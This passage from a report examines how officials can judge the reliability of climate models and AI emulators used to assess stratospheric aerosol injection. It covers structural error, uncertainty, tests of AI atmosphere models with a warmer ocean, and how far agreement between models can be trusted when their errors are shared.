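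Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to generalise from the pond. A system is structurally stable if a sufficiently small change in its equations changes its trajectories only a little. Mathematicians have proved that some systems are not stable and cannot even be approximated by stable ones. Frigg and colleagues therefore want to shift the burden of proof to anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model, who should first have to argue that it is stable. They acknowledge that nobody has rigorously proved that instability makes probability forecasts diverge as they do in the pond, and call this step a plausibility argument.

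The combination of structural error and instability is known as the hawkmoth effect, a name that *Climate modelling and structural stability* says people sometimes use loosely. The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin objected to the argument in two 2016 papers, and Nabergall, Winsberg and colleagues continued the criticism in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017). The 2017 paper accepts that model error sometimes destroys a forecast's skill faster than ordinary chaos does, and it discusses ozone chemistry and Hurricane Sandy. But it calls for case-by-case evidence instead of a general presumption against nonlinear models. The critics also say that Frigg's group misunderstands what the theorems and the pond example can establish.

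The critics have a point about the theorems. A system is structurally unstable if some changes to its equations, however small, alter its trajectories by more than a small amount. This definition doesn't specify how many changes have this effect, how soon it appears, or whether the actual error in a given climate model is one of them. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can produce probabilities fit for decisions. Applying this claim to a particular model requires knowing whether its dynamics are structurally unstable, and nobody has a general answer for large climate models.

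The pond example also counts more heavily against a detailed forecast for one region and year than against a projection of average global cooling. By weeks 16 and 32, the two sets of probabilities had become similar again because both were approaching the system's long-run pattern. Climate projections mostly concern long-run patterns, such as average temperature over decades, rather than the atmosphere's state on a given date. Frigg and colleagues answer that similar equations need not always have similar long-run patterns, which weakens this distinction but does not remove it.

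On either view, a developer cannot defend a model's probabilities merely by showing that its equations are close to the right ones. The simple machine's forecast fails even though the machine involves no chaos. The developer also needs evidence that small changes in the model's equations leave the relevant forecast roughly the same, and can get some by making such changes and running the model again. An official can ask for this evidence without settling the philosophical dispute.

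### Why added detail can widen the uncertainty

People naturally respond to a missing process by adding it to the model, and AI agents have made that easier, but the larger model may give a wider range of answers. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, studied models for which no data exist to check the output. Each new process brings parameters whose values people know only roughly, and these uncertainties can amplify one another.

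Puy and colleagues measure this with a model's effective dimensions. They divide the output variance among the parameters acting alone, in pairs, in threes and so on. One measure of dimension is the number of parameters that account for more than 5 per cent of the variance, alone or in combination. The other is the size of the largest combinations needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance. In more than two million artificial models, uncertainty tended to rise as the researchers added parameters and allowed them to interact in larger groups. But adding parameters without such interactions did not necessarily increase uncertainty, and some models with quite different dimensions had the same output variance.

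A model of buried nuclear waste shows the effect. It follows radioactive material from the repository into a surrounding buffer, then into the rock, and finally into drinking water. The number of influential parameters rises from one to two, five and six over these four stages, and uncertainty grows most between the buffer and the rock. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose people eventually receive, because the model supports the first limit much better. An official reviewing SAI could look for a similar point in the chain from injected sulphur to particles, sunlight, temperature, rainfall and harvests, and avoid basing the decision on results beyond it.

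A wider range doesn't make the more detailed model worse. Puy and colleagues measure the spread of a model's output, not its distance from reality, and that spread doesn't include uncertainty about processes the model omits. If the modeller of the simple machine added a term for friction, the data would only loosely determine the strength of the friction. The predicted range at an effort of 20 would become several times as wide, but it would usually include the true value of 6.5, which the straight line's range never did. An official who chooses the model with the narrowest error bars may therefore be choosing the one that omits the most.

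### Which structures an error bar covers

Another example from Puy and colleagues shows that an error bar can depend heavily on a single equation. To estimate the water needed to irrigate wheat, modellers first calculate how much water a reference crop such as grass loses to the air. About 50 equations exist for this, with no agreement on which is best, and the results of two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. The researchers chose between those two at random in each run. The number of influential parameters rose only from five to six, but the uncertainty in the final estimate became much larger than with either equation alone. A study that used one equation and varied only its inputs would have reported the smaller uncertainty, and readers could not have told from the result that another equation existed.

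*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) lists the reasons a model's output may differ from reality: errors in starting values, outside influences or parameters, wrong or incomplete science, programming bugs, and inaccurate solution of the equations. O'Hagan, a statistician, complains that the usual tools of applied mathematics carry input uncertainty through to the output but leave out structural error and the error from replacing a slow model with a fast approximation. The latter error matters for any emulator trained on a physics-based model.

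For any error bar, an official should therefore ask which structures it covers. The answer depends on how the developers produced it.

| How the developers produced the error bar | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs from slightly different starting states | Natural variability in one model | Doubt about parameters and structure |
| Runs with varied parameters | Doubt about the numbers in one set of equations | Every other set of equations |
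| Calibration with a discrepancy term | Structural error under conditions like those observed | Most structural error under new conditions, unless independent knowledge constrains it |
| Runs with several alternative equations or models | Differences among those alternatives | Errors that all the alternatives share |

The developers should state what they varied to get a range beside the range itself. Suppose they report that an injection programme would cool the planet by 0.8 to 1.2°C, and that they got this range by varying the parameters of one scheme for the growth of sulphate particles. The official's briefing should then say that the cooling would be 0.8 to 1.2°C if that scheme has the right form, and name the other schemes that nobody has run.

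## Testing the model under the conditions the intervention would create

An official can learn some of what an error bar leaves out by testing the model under conditions like those the intervention would create. A good forecasting record is evidence about a world in which nobody has intervened, but people easily treat it as a reason to skip this test.

AI hurricane forecasts show how strong that evidence can be. *WeatherNext* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from the company's model were, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts when checked against the storms of 2023 and 2024. The model has also done well in real time. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September of the 2026 season it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' paths by as much as 30 per cent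 at five days and kept pace with them on storm strength. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

Quick checks also expose faults. Lowry describes a European AI model that showed great promise in predicting storms' paths in 2025 but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple historical average. Its developers saw that it greatly underestimated strong storms, and in August 2026 they introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season.

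Nobody can correct a climate intervention this way, because the outcomes arrive too late. Forecasting a storm also doesn't change it, so the relations the model learned between sea temperature, wind and pressure still hold. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would change some of the relations a model had learned.

### Eight models with a warmer ocean

AIMIP Phase 1, published in May 2026, tested eight AI models of the atmosphere from six groups, first on past conditions and then with an ocean warmer than any in their training data. Many of the researchers who ran it also build these models. The developers trained the models on data for 1979 to 2014 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Each model then simulated 1979 to 2024 five times, using observed sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs. The last ten years were the test period, although the training data for one model, DLESyM,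 included the first year and a half of it. The organisers barred carbon dioxide as an input because it rises so steadily that a model can use it to identify the year and memorise when particular El Niños occurred.

Most of the AI models reproduced the average climate with smaller errors than the physics-based model that Henn and colleagues used for comparison. The comparison favours the AI models because every model was scored against ERA5, which the physics-based model was not trained on. Most of the AI models also captured the effects of El Niño slightly better. They did less well on warming. Most were too cold in the test period, and some missed much of the rise in temperature.

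The researchers then raised the sea temperature everywhere by 2°C, and in further runs by 4°C. Nobody has observed these conditions, but theory and physics-based models both predict that land would warm more than the ocean because its surface is drier.

| AI model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land temperature when the ocean is warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Close to observed | Rises more than the ocean's |
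| DLESyM | Close to observed | Rises more than the ocean's |
| ArchesWeather (two versions) | Close to observed | Rises about as much as the ocean's |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too weak | Falls |
| cBottle-1.3 | Too weak | Falls |
| MD-1.5 | Too weak | Falls |

The three models that cooled the land had also warmed too little in the withheld years, so testing on those years did reveal a sign of trouble. ArchesWeather followed the recent warming well but showed no extra warming over land, a fault the same test did not reveal. With only six distinct designs, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

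Henn and colleagues looked for a technical cause. The models need some value for sea temperature over land, and several of them use a constant, which stayed the same when the researchers warmed the ocean. This does not explain the results, because ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM both avoid such filler values, yet the land cooled in one and warmed in the other.

### Realistic rainfall and unrealistic energy

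Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature*, examined three such models more closely. They ran each for ten years with a normal ocean and ten years with an ocean 2°C warmer, and compared the changes with those in AM4, a physics-based model. AIMIP also used AM4 for comparison, so the two studies do not give independent evidence about the right answer.

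| Model | Land warms more than ocean | Extra warming high above the tropics | Increase in extreme tropical rain per degree | Net heat flow at the top of the atmosphere as the ocean warms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cBottle | No | No | 4.5% | The planet gains heat |
| ACE2-ERA5 | No | No | 3.1% | The planet loses heat, but much less than in AM4 |
| NeuralGCM | Yes | Yes | 3.8% | The model has no output for this |
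| AM4 | Yes | Yes | 4.6% | The planet loses heat |

In all three AI models, global rainfall increased by about as much as in physics-based models, roughly 3 per cent per degree of warming. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the models could learn this from today's weather, because warmer air already holds more water vapour and moist air already brings more rain. Some of the agreement came from errors that cancelled out. Heavy tropical rain starts once the air holds enough vapour, and that threshold should rise as the climate warms. In some of the models the threshold rose too little, which produced too much rain, but rain in the moistest air also strengthened too little.

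An official who looked only at rainfall might have accepted all three models, including cBottle, in which the warmer planet absorbed still more heat. If cBottle's ocean could respond, the warming would never stop. In the two fully learned models, cBottle and ACE2-ERA5, the vertical circulation also carried air through the Earth's surface at some latitudes, which is physically impossible.

NeuralGCM did better, probably in part because it calculates the large-scale movement of air from physical equations. But DLESyM also warmed the land correctly in AIMIP without such equations, so a model can respond plausibly without them. NeuralGCM still had faults. Unlike AM4, it cooled the stratosphere markedly when the ocean warmed, and the stratosphere is where SAI would put its particles. It also became unstable with one set of sea temperatures and on some types of computer chip.

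*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2, and a Hybrid* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM with observed trends from 1981 to 2014. Both matched or beat physics-based models on many of these trends, though both underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the south-western United States. ACE2-ERA5, which had trained on most of those years, reproduced the warming at different heights over the northern mid-latitudes better than NeuralGCM did. Someone choosing between the two by that result would have picked ACE2-ERA5, even though it is the one that fails when the ocean warms.

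### Correlations in place of causes

In *AI and climate modeling update*, Gavin (2026), a climate scientist who writes for RealClimate, argues that AI emulators learn correlations and carry them forward as if they will persist. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a model trained to predict the next few hours learns to predict little change, which improves its forecasts. But if a researcher suddenly warms the model's ocean, this tendency keeps the simulated air close to its earlier state, whereas a physics-based model would warm the air.

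Training on inputs that rise together can also leave a model unable to separate their effects. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2 in global machine* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with ACE, a family of emulators that includes ACE2-ERA5. One version was trained on simulations of the period since 1940, in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together. The researchers then let the sea warm as observed but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. The emulator's near-surface air warmed by only about 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020, far too little, because the emulator had tied warming more to carbon dioxide than to sea temperature.

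This can't be the whole explanation, since ACE2.1-ERA5 had no carbon dioxide input in AIMIP and still cooled the land. Uniform ocean warming also plays a part, because nothing in the training data resembles it. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of ocean, a pattern similar to the El Niño events common in the training data, cBottle lost heat to space as it should.

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would leave the ocean too cool for the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, because the particles would hold temperatures down without removing the gas. In the uniform-warming tests, the ocean is instead too warm. The nearest standard experiment is a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, in which the ocean is at first too cool for the new concentration and takes years to catch up. An official assessing SAI should give that experiment more weight than uniform warming, although neither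 includes the particles.

### How far better training helps

One remedy is to hide some of the inputs during training, so that the model cannot rely on any single one. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, randomly hid between 0 and 20 of the emulator's 43 inputs in each training step. They also had the model predict temperatures as differences from the global average surface temperature. With both changes, the emulator underestimated the warming trend of 2015–2024 by 0.18°C per decade, compared with 0.28°C without masking. Its typical temperature error fell from 0.40 to 0.27°C.

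The gain depends on combining the two changes, since masking alone raised the typical temperature error in those years from 0.30 to 0.51°C. Even with both changes, masking made the emulator's estimate of total moisture in the air less accurate over the test period. The emulator still warmed too slowly, and these scores cover the recent past, so they don't test how it performs with an ocean several degrees warmer.

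A second remedy is to train the emulator on a physics-based model run in several climates. The magazine Eos describes an early version, ACE2-SOM, which ran with a simplified ocean. Clark and colleagues trained it on simulated climates with one, two and four times the recent concentration of carbon dioxide. It correctly warmed the land more than the ocean. But when they suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the atmosphere jumped almost at once to its final state, although the ocean had barely begun to warm. The ocean and carbon dioxide were in balance in every training climate, so the emulator had no examples of the ocean lagging behind carbon dioxide.

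Clark and colleagues then produced such examples deliberately. They ran nine five-year simulations with the physics-based model, warming the ocean by 1°C a year. Every 30 days, they reset carbon dioxide to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. The resulting climates are unrealistic, but carbon dioxide in them is almost unrelated to sea temperature, so the emulator has to learn the effect of each separately. They mixed 30 years of these runs with 60 years of ordinary simulations.

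The new emulator matched the physics-based model closely. With an ocean 4°C warmer, its typical error in the temperature change was 0.22°C. After a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the lower atmosphere, the stratosphere and rainfall all changed at the right pace. A version trained without the random runs failed this test and had not reached the right climate even after ten simulated years. Forcing that version to conserve energy slowed its false response but did not correct it. The emulator trained with the random runs nearly conserved energy even without that constraint.

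The random runs solve the problem only for the inputs the researchers varied. Clark and colleagues did not vary aerosols, which spread unevenly and may need a different kind of training run.

*Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (Womack, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) tests simpler emulators, which predict global temperature directly from emissions, on solar geoengineering. An emulator trained on six standard emissions scenarios overestimated the cooling from sulphur. On G6sulfur, a GeoMIP experiment that uses sulphur injection to limit warming in a high-emissions world, it followed the temperature until injection began and then predicted too little warming. In the standard scenarios, pollutants rise and fall together, so an emulator can do well on them without learning each one's effect.

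Womack and colleagues then used an optimiser to design an artificial emissions path for training an emulator more effectively. Trained on that single path, the emulator reproduced the GeoMIP experiments almost perfectly, but the optimiser had used those experiments as targets. The simple climate model used in the exercise also treated the sulphur as ordinary pollution near the ground, and needed unrealistically large amounts to match the intended cooling. Stronger evidence comes from several scenarios kept out of the optimisation, on which the emulator did much better than the standard one. The variety of the targets mattered as well as how unusual they were. When the only targets were two idealised carbon dioxide experiments, the emulator was far worse than the standard one on most other scenarios.

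### A test procedure

A reviewer should first list what the intervention would change and check that the model has an input for each item. For SAI, the list includes the particles, the sunlight they block, the heat they absorb and the carbon dioxide that stays in the air. Many models lack some of these inputs. ACE2-ERA5 has no input for aerosols, and NeuralGCM has none for aerosols or greenhouse gases. The developers can't test such a model on SAI until they add the missing inputs.

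The reviewer next checks conservation by asking for regional and global budgets of air, water and energy during the simulated intervention. Energy need not balance exactly, since the physics-based model that Clark and colleagues emulate has a constant unexplained heating of 1.13 watts per square metre. A fair standard is that an emulator's imbalance should be no larger or more variable than that of the model it copies.

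Many emulators correct their output after every step so that a budget, such as the water budget, balances. A balanced budget then shows only that the correction works, and the correction can itself introduce errors. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled in ACE2-SOM, moisture in the air rose much too fast, and the emulator's water correction cut rainfall by almost 1 millimetre a day to compensate, about ten times the decrease in the physics-based model. The reviewer should therefore ask how large the corrections became during the test.

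The third check compares the model with responses that scientists can derive from theory. The reviewer should write down the expected answers before seeing the results. For SAI, useful ones include:

- **Warmer ocean, unchanged carbon dioxide.** Land warms more than the ocean, global rainfall rises by about 3 per cent per degree, and the planet loses more heat to space.
- **More carbon dioxide, unchanged ocean.** Less heat escapes to space at once, the stratosphere cools over several weeks, and global rainfall falls slightly.
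- **Less sunlight, high carbon dioxide.** The surface cools, but rainfall does not simply return to its level in an earlier climate of the same temperature, because the extra carbon dioxide still suppresses it.
- **Sulphate in the stratosphere.** The layer that contains the particles warms, because they absorb some heat as well as reflecting sunlight.

The reviewer should check the speed of each response as well as its final size. ACE2-SOM eventually reached a reasonable climate after carbon dioxide quadrupled, but its stratosphere adjusted in less than 15 days, compared with about 60 in the physics-based model. This kind of fault matters for stratospheric aerosol injection because officials also need to know what would happen in the first months after injection began or stopped.

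### Pinatubo as a test

Models can be compared with the real atmosphere after the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, because satellites measured the particles. Early in 1992, the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues at NASA used a physics-based model to forecast a temporary global cooling of about half a degree, and roughly that much followed.

An AI-built model can appear to reproduce the cooling after the 1991 Pinatubo eruption without representing the volcanic particles. If it receives observed sea temperatures as input, those temperatures already include much of the cooling. The eruption also falls within the AIMIP models' training period, 1979–2014. For a fair test, developers need to give the model an aerosol input, retrain it without the years 1991 to 1993, and connect it to an ocean model that calculates sea temperatures. They can then supply the measured optical depth of the particle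 layer and compare the simulated cooling with the observed cooling.

Even a fair test against the 1991 Pinatubo eruption covers only a brief pulse of sulphur, too short for the deep ocean to respond much. Continuous injection would add sulphur to a layer that already contained droplets, and some of it would make those droplets larger. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall sooner, so a model could reproduce Pinatubo well and still overestimate the cooling from each tonne injected in the thirtieth year. An El Niño was also warming the planet in 1991 and 1992, which makes the size of the volcanic cooling less certain.

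Pinatubo is most useful for checking fast processes: how much sunlight the particles block, how much they warm the stratosphere, and how quickly the land cools and recovers. For slower processes, such as the ocean's response and droplet growth under continuous injection, the reviewer needs theory or detailed physics-based simulations.

### Extreme inputs and private tests

Some faults appear only when a reviewer tests the model well beyond the proposal. The reviewer can set the injection to zero, multiply it by five, confine it to one hemisphere or stop it abruptly. These tests don't have to be sensible policies. The reviewer looks for effects with the wrong sign, sudden jumps and changes that appear before their cause could have produced them.

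Very long runs also belong in this group of tests. Clark and colleagues ran their new emulator for 1,000 simulated years in each of four steady climates. Three runs stayed stable. In the fourth, water almost vanished from the stratosphere in year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6°C over about eight years, although no input had changed. The researchers haven't found the cause. An official who saw only a 50-year simulation would probably miss this fault, but an intervention that disturbs the stratosphere might trigger it sooner.

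A failed test should rule out the outputs that depend on the faulty process, and sometimes the whole model. For example, cBottle's energy error disqualifies it from estimating how much cooling SAI would produce, however realistic its rainfall looks. A pass removes only one reason for distrust, and only relative to the reference the reviewer used. The 0.22°C error in Clark and colleagues' emulator is its difference from another model, so the emulator would still pass if both lacked a process that SAI would set off.

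Tests also lose value once developers know them. Uniform warming is now a standard benchmark, and a team can train a model until it passes. A reviewer should therefore keep at least one experiment secret until the developers have frozen the model. For a stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) proposal, the experiment could combine high carbon dioxide, a cool ocean and a particle layer of a size and latitude that appear nowhere in the training data. A physics-based model, run separately, would provide the result to compare against.

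## How much to trust agreement between models

When a reviewer runs a private experiment in both the AI-built model and a separate physics-based model, matching results are good evidence only if the two models were unlikely to have the same error. Two thermometers from one faulty batch can agree to within a tenth of a degree while both read two degrees too high, and a third from that batch would not expose the fault.

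### Counting models that share errors

Statisticians describe shared error with a correlation, r. It is 0 if one model's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if all the models make the same error. For N equally accurate models in which every pair has the same correlation, the effective number of independent models is:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula comes from the error of an average. If each model's error has variance σ², a measure of its typical size, then the average of N models has an error variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, while the average of n independent models has σ²/n. The effective number is the value of n that makes these equal. Eight models with r = 0.6 therefore count as 8/5.2, or about 1.5, independent models.

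| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

However many models a reviewer adds, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

Shared error also narrows the spread between models, because it moves all of them in the same direction. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, show that the real uncertainty is the variance between models divided by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the models' errors. A correlation of 0.75 doubles the width of the error bar, and 0.99 makes it ten times as wide. They tried values from 0 to 0.75 on 15 models' projections of British temperatures, but said they had no real idea which value was right and that it might be as high as 0.99.

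### Why r is rarely known

To calculate r, a researcher needs the models' errors, and therefore the outcome they were meant to predict. Epidemic forecasters get an outcome every week. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble had 34 per cent less error than a simple baseline, hardly better than the best single model's 33 per cent. If the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated, the reduction would have been 97 per cent.

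Climate scientists can make a similar calculation only for past climates. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, for 1979 to 1999. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. For 24 models, the formula above gives an effective number of 4.3 at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.6 at 0.6. Pennell and Reichler used different formulas and got 7.5 to 9, but only after removing the error pattern common to all the models. When they left it in, one of their two methods gave three to four.

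An official needs to worry about the common pattern. Annan and Hargreaves (2017) show in *On the meaning of independence in climate science* that if the models contained eight independent estimates, each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of all eight missing on the same side would be 1 in 128. The models' range for the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, 2.1 to 4.4°C, would then contain the true value with 99 per cent probability. Annan and Hargreaves find such confidence unrealistic, given the limitations that all climate models share.

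An estimate of r from past errors may also be far too low for an intervention. If all the models omit a process that only sustained injection would set off, the omission doesn't affect their past errors, but their predictions for the intervention would all err in the same direction. Jewson and Hawkins propose tuning each model on data up to 1980, 1985 and so on, then comparing its forecasts with what happened next. With data up to 2010, this gives only four tests of a 15-year forecast, and none of them involves injection. An official can still try several values of r and see whether the decision changes.

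AI agents make it easy to build a rival model, but the rival may share the first model's errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, and errors were not detectably more alike within model families. Nobody has shown that these correlations carry over from answering questions to writing climate code, but they are still a reason not to treat a second model as an independent check merely because it comes from a different AI company. In the El Niño exercise, nine models from different agents relied on only two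 mechanisms.

### Four models with the same cooling per tonne

The GeoMIP experiment G6-1.5K-SAI is an example of agreement that may mean little. *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four physics-based models: CESM and E3SM from the United States, MIROC from Japan and UKESM from Britain. All four follow the same moderate emissions scenario. From 2035 to 2084, sulphur dioxide enters each model's stratosphere about 21 kilometres up, half at 30° north and half at 30° south. A feedback controller adjusts the amount every year to hold the global temperature at its 2020–2039 average.

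In the last twenty years of the experiment, the four models needed 12.5 ± 2.8 million tonnes a year (± one standard deviation across models). The totals differ largely because the models predict different amounts of warming to offset. But each million tonnes a year produced almost the same cooling in all four, 0.11 ± 0.01°C. That figure is also within the range researchers usually quote, so an official might take it for the most reliable number in the proposal.

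That number is the product of two others:

cooling per tonne = AOD per tonne × cooling per unit of AOD

Aerosol optical depth (AOD) per tonne depends on how the particles form, grow, spread and fall. Cooling per unit of AOD depends mostly on how the climate responds once the layer is in place. CESM and UKESM produce more AOD per tonne but less cooling per unit of AOD than E3SM and MIROC.

Two models can agree on the amount of cooling while disagreeing on the steps that produce it. In an invented example with round numbers, Model A produces an aerosol optical depth (AOD) of 0.016 per million tonnes and cools by 7°C per unit of AOD. Model B produces half as much AOD and cools twice as much per unit, so both models give 0.11°C of cooling per million tonnes.

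| | 7°C per unit of AOD | 14°C per unit of AOD |
|---|---|---|
| **AOD of 0.008 per million tonnes** | 0.06°C | 0.11°C (model B) |
| **AOD of 0.016 per million tonnes** | 0.11°C (model A) | 0.22°C |

If model A is right about the particles and model B is right about the climate, the true cooling is 0.22°C, and 1°C of cooling takes about 4.5 million tonnes a year. If model A is right about the climate and model B is right about the particles, it takes about 18 million. The official would have gotten an estimate of 9 million from either model.

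### Shared particle schemes and the same eruptions

Another reason Lee and colleagues doubt the agreement is that the models have too much in common. All four use modal particle schemes, which describe droplet sizes with a few bell-shaped curves of preset width, and CESM and E3SM use versions of the same code. Modelers developed or checked all four schemes using the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, but no observed event resembles decades of heavy injection. The schemes reproduce Pinatubo's optical depth well, yet the models still disagree about AOD per tonne under continuous injection, so fitting the eruption was not enough to determine that quantity.

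The particles behave differently across the models in ways the total does not show. Sulphur stays in the air for about eight months in UKESM and for 12 to 18 months in the other three models. The typical particle radius peaks at 0.3 to 0.35 micrometres in UKESM and at 0.4 to 0.45 micrometres in CESM. MIROC uses a fixed range of particle sizes to calculate how much sunlight the particles reflect, so particle growth cannot directly weaken the cooling in that model.

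The true particle size could lie outside the range of all four models. *Aerosol Size Distribution*, by Reflective, which supports research on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), estimates that a radius above 0.5 micrometres would roughly halve the cooling per tonne, and calls such a radius "not improbable". It cites a 2022 study by Laakso and colleagues in which sorting particles into separate size bins (a sectional scheme) raised the radius from 0.4 to 0.65 micrometres. Most of the models also use a formula that overestimates the formation of new particles by orders of magnitude compared with laboratory experiments.

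Another shared error may act in the opposite direction. Reflective's *Stratospheric Transport of Aerosols* reports that air moves through the stratosphere too fast in climate models, including CESM and particularly UKESM, which suggests that the models remove the particles too soon. Slower circulation would keep more particles aloft to reflect sunlight but also give them longer to grow. According to the same page, the models' agreement on cooling per tonne "may be by chance".

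Agreement with G6sulfur, GeoMIP's previous SAI experiment, adds little. Three models that simulated the sulphur directly in that experiment also gave about 0.1°C of cooling per million tonnes, but two of them were CESM and an earlier UKESM. Two German models, which calculated AOD separately and then fed it into the climate simulation, gave less cooling per tonne. The difference in method may explain their lower figure, so their results don't show that the other models are wrong, only that agreement was weaker among models that handled the particles differently.

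### Where models disagree

An earlier set of simulations included a wider range of particle schemes. In *Climate response to off-equatorial stratospheric sulfur injections in three Earth system models*, Visioni, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) simulated injecting sulphur at one location at a time in CESM, UKESM and two versions of GISS, a NASA model. The cooling per unit of AOD ranged from 4.7°C in CESM to 16.7°C in one version of GISS. A layer with an AOD of 0.1 would therefore cool the climate by about 0.5°C in the first and 1.7°C in the second. They ran each simulation only once in each model. G6-1.5K-SAI did not include GISS, so the newer results alone show less disagreement than researchers had already found.

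Visioni and colleagues also found that, once they allowed for the overall size of the response, the models largely agreed on how the cooling differed between the hemispheres and how the tropical rain belt moved. An official could trust these patterns more than the number of tonnes, provided the models do not share errors that affect the patterns.

Closely related models can disagree sharply. Fasullo and Richter (2023), in *Dependence of strategic solar climate intervention on background scenario and model physics*, compared two generations of CESM from the same research centre. Both used similar controllers to hold steady the global temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. The older model's controller put most of the sulphur at 30° north and 30° south and almost none at 15° south, where the newer model's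 controller put most of it.

Fasullo and Richter traced part of the difference to clouds. When they quadrupled carbon dioxide but left the sea temperature unchanged, the northern hemisphere absorbed 2.4 watts per square metre more than the southern in the older model, and only 0.4 more in the newer one. The Atlantic current that carries heat northwards also strengthened under SAI in one model and weakened in the other. The two experiments also used different emissions of ordinary pollution. Fasullo and Richter added that the contrast would probably have been less striking if the controller had only had to hold the global temperature.

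G6-1.5K-SAI uses such a controller and fixes the injection sites, so this kind of disagreement appears in the resulting climates rather than in where the sulphur is injected. CESM cools most of the northern hemisphere too much and most of the southern too little. MIROC and UKESM slightly overcool much of the tropics and middle latitudes and leave extra warmth near one or both poles. Reviewers should therefore check which quantities an experiment holds fixed before counting agreement on those quantities as a result.

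Physical theory independently supports some of the agreement among the four models. In all of them, SAI cools land more than ocean and leaves less global rainfall than in the reference period. Theory gives less guidance on tropical rainfall, and the models differ. Even without SAI, warming moves Pacific rain southwards in CESM and northwards in E3SM.

Differences between models can be larger than differences between the options being compared. Hirasawa (2026) used the same four models to simulate how three strategies would affect six monsoon regions. The strategies were SAI at middle latitudes, seasonal SAI at high latitudes, and brightening clouds over mid-latitude oceans. For most combinations of region and measure (such as the start of the rains or the number of wet days), the result depended more on the model than on the strategy. An official who ranked the strategies for one of these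 regions using a single model could easily get the reverse ranking from another.

South Asia was the only region where results differed more between strategies than between models on most measures, so the choice of strategy matters there even after allowing for the known disagreement between models. This comparison would not reveal any error that all four models share in simulating the South Asian monsoon.

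### The spread of AI and physics-based ensembles

AI models of the atmosphere can share errors because they often learn from the same data. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists ten AI weather models from different developers, all trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined two AI weather models and one AI climate model. All three predicted northern winter temperatures on land that were too low, similar to those of 15 to 20 years earlier, so their average would also be too low.

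Landsberg and colleagues found that the variance between AI models for monthly land temperature was 0.73 squared degrees, against 2.18 for physics-based models. With a warmer ocean, the AI variance rose to 1.42, though this figure ranged from 0.78 to 1.70 depending on which models and months were included. For 2015–2024, which was withheld from training, the AI variance was 0.69, so testing on those years did not reveal that the models would disagree more with a warmer ocean. The AI models had agreed partly because they had all learned the same seasonal cycle, and the gap between the AI and physics-based ensembles was smaller for yearly averages.

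These figures leave out two AI models whose results varied unrealistically little from run to run. The method also somewhat overestimates the variance between models because each ensemble has only five, but correcting for this did not change the comparison.

A wide spread can overstate uncertainty. Landsberg and colleagues checked where the ERA5 values fell within each ensemble's range. If an ensemble's spread is right, a tenth of them should fall in each tenth of the range. Too many fell near the middle of the physics-based ensemble's range, so its spread was too wide. The AI ensemble's spread was only slightly too narrow, but this better result is unsurprising because its models were trained on ERA5.

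The test covered past conditions with observed sea temperatures, and the researchers first removed each model's average error. It therefore does not show that physics-based models give a wide enough range to be safe for SAI.

### Choosing models that could disagree

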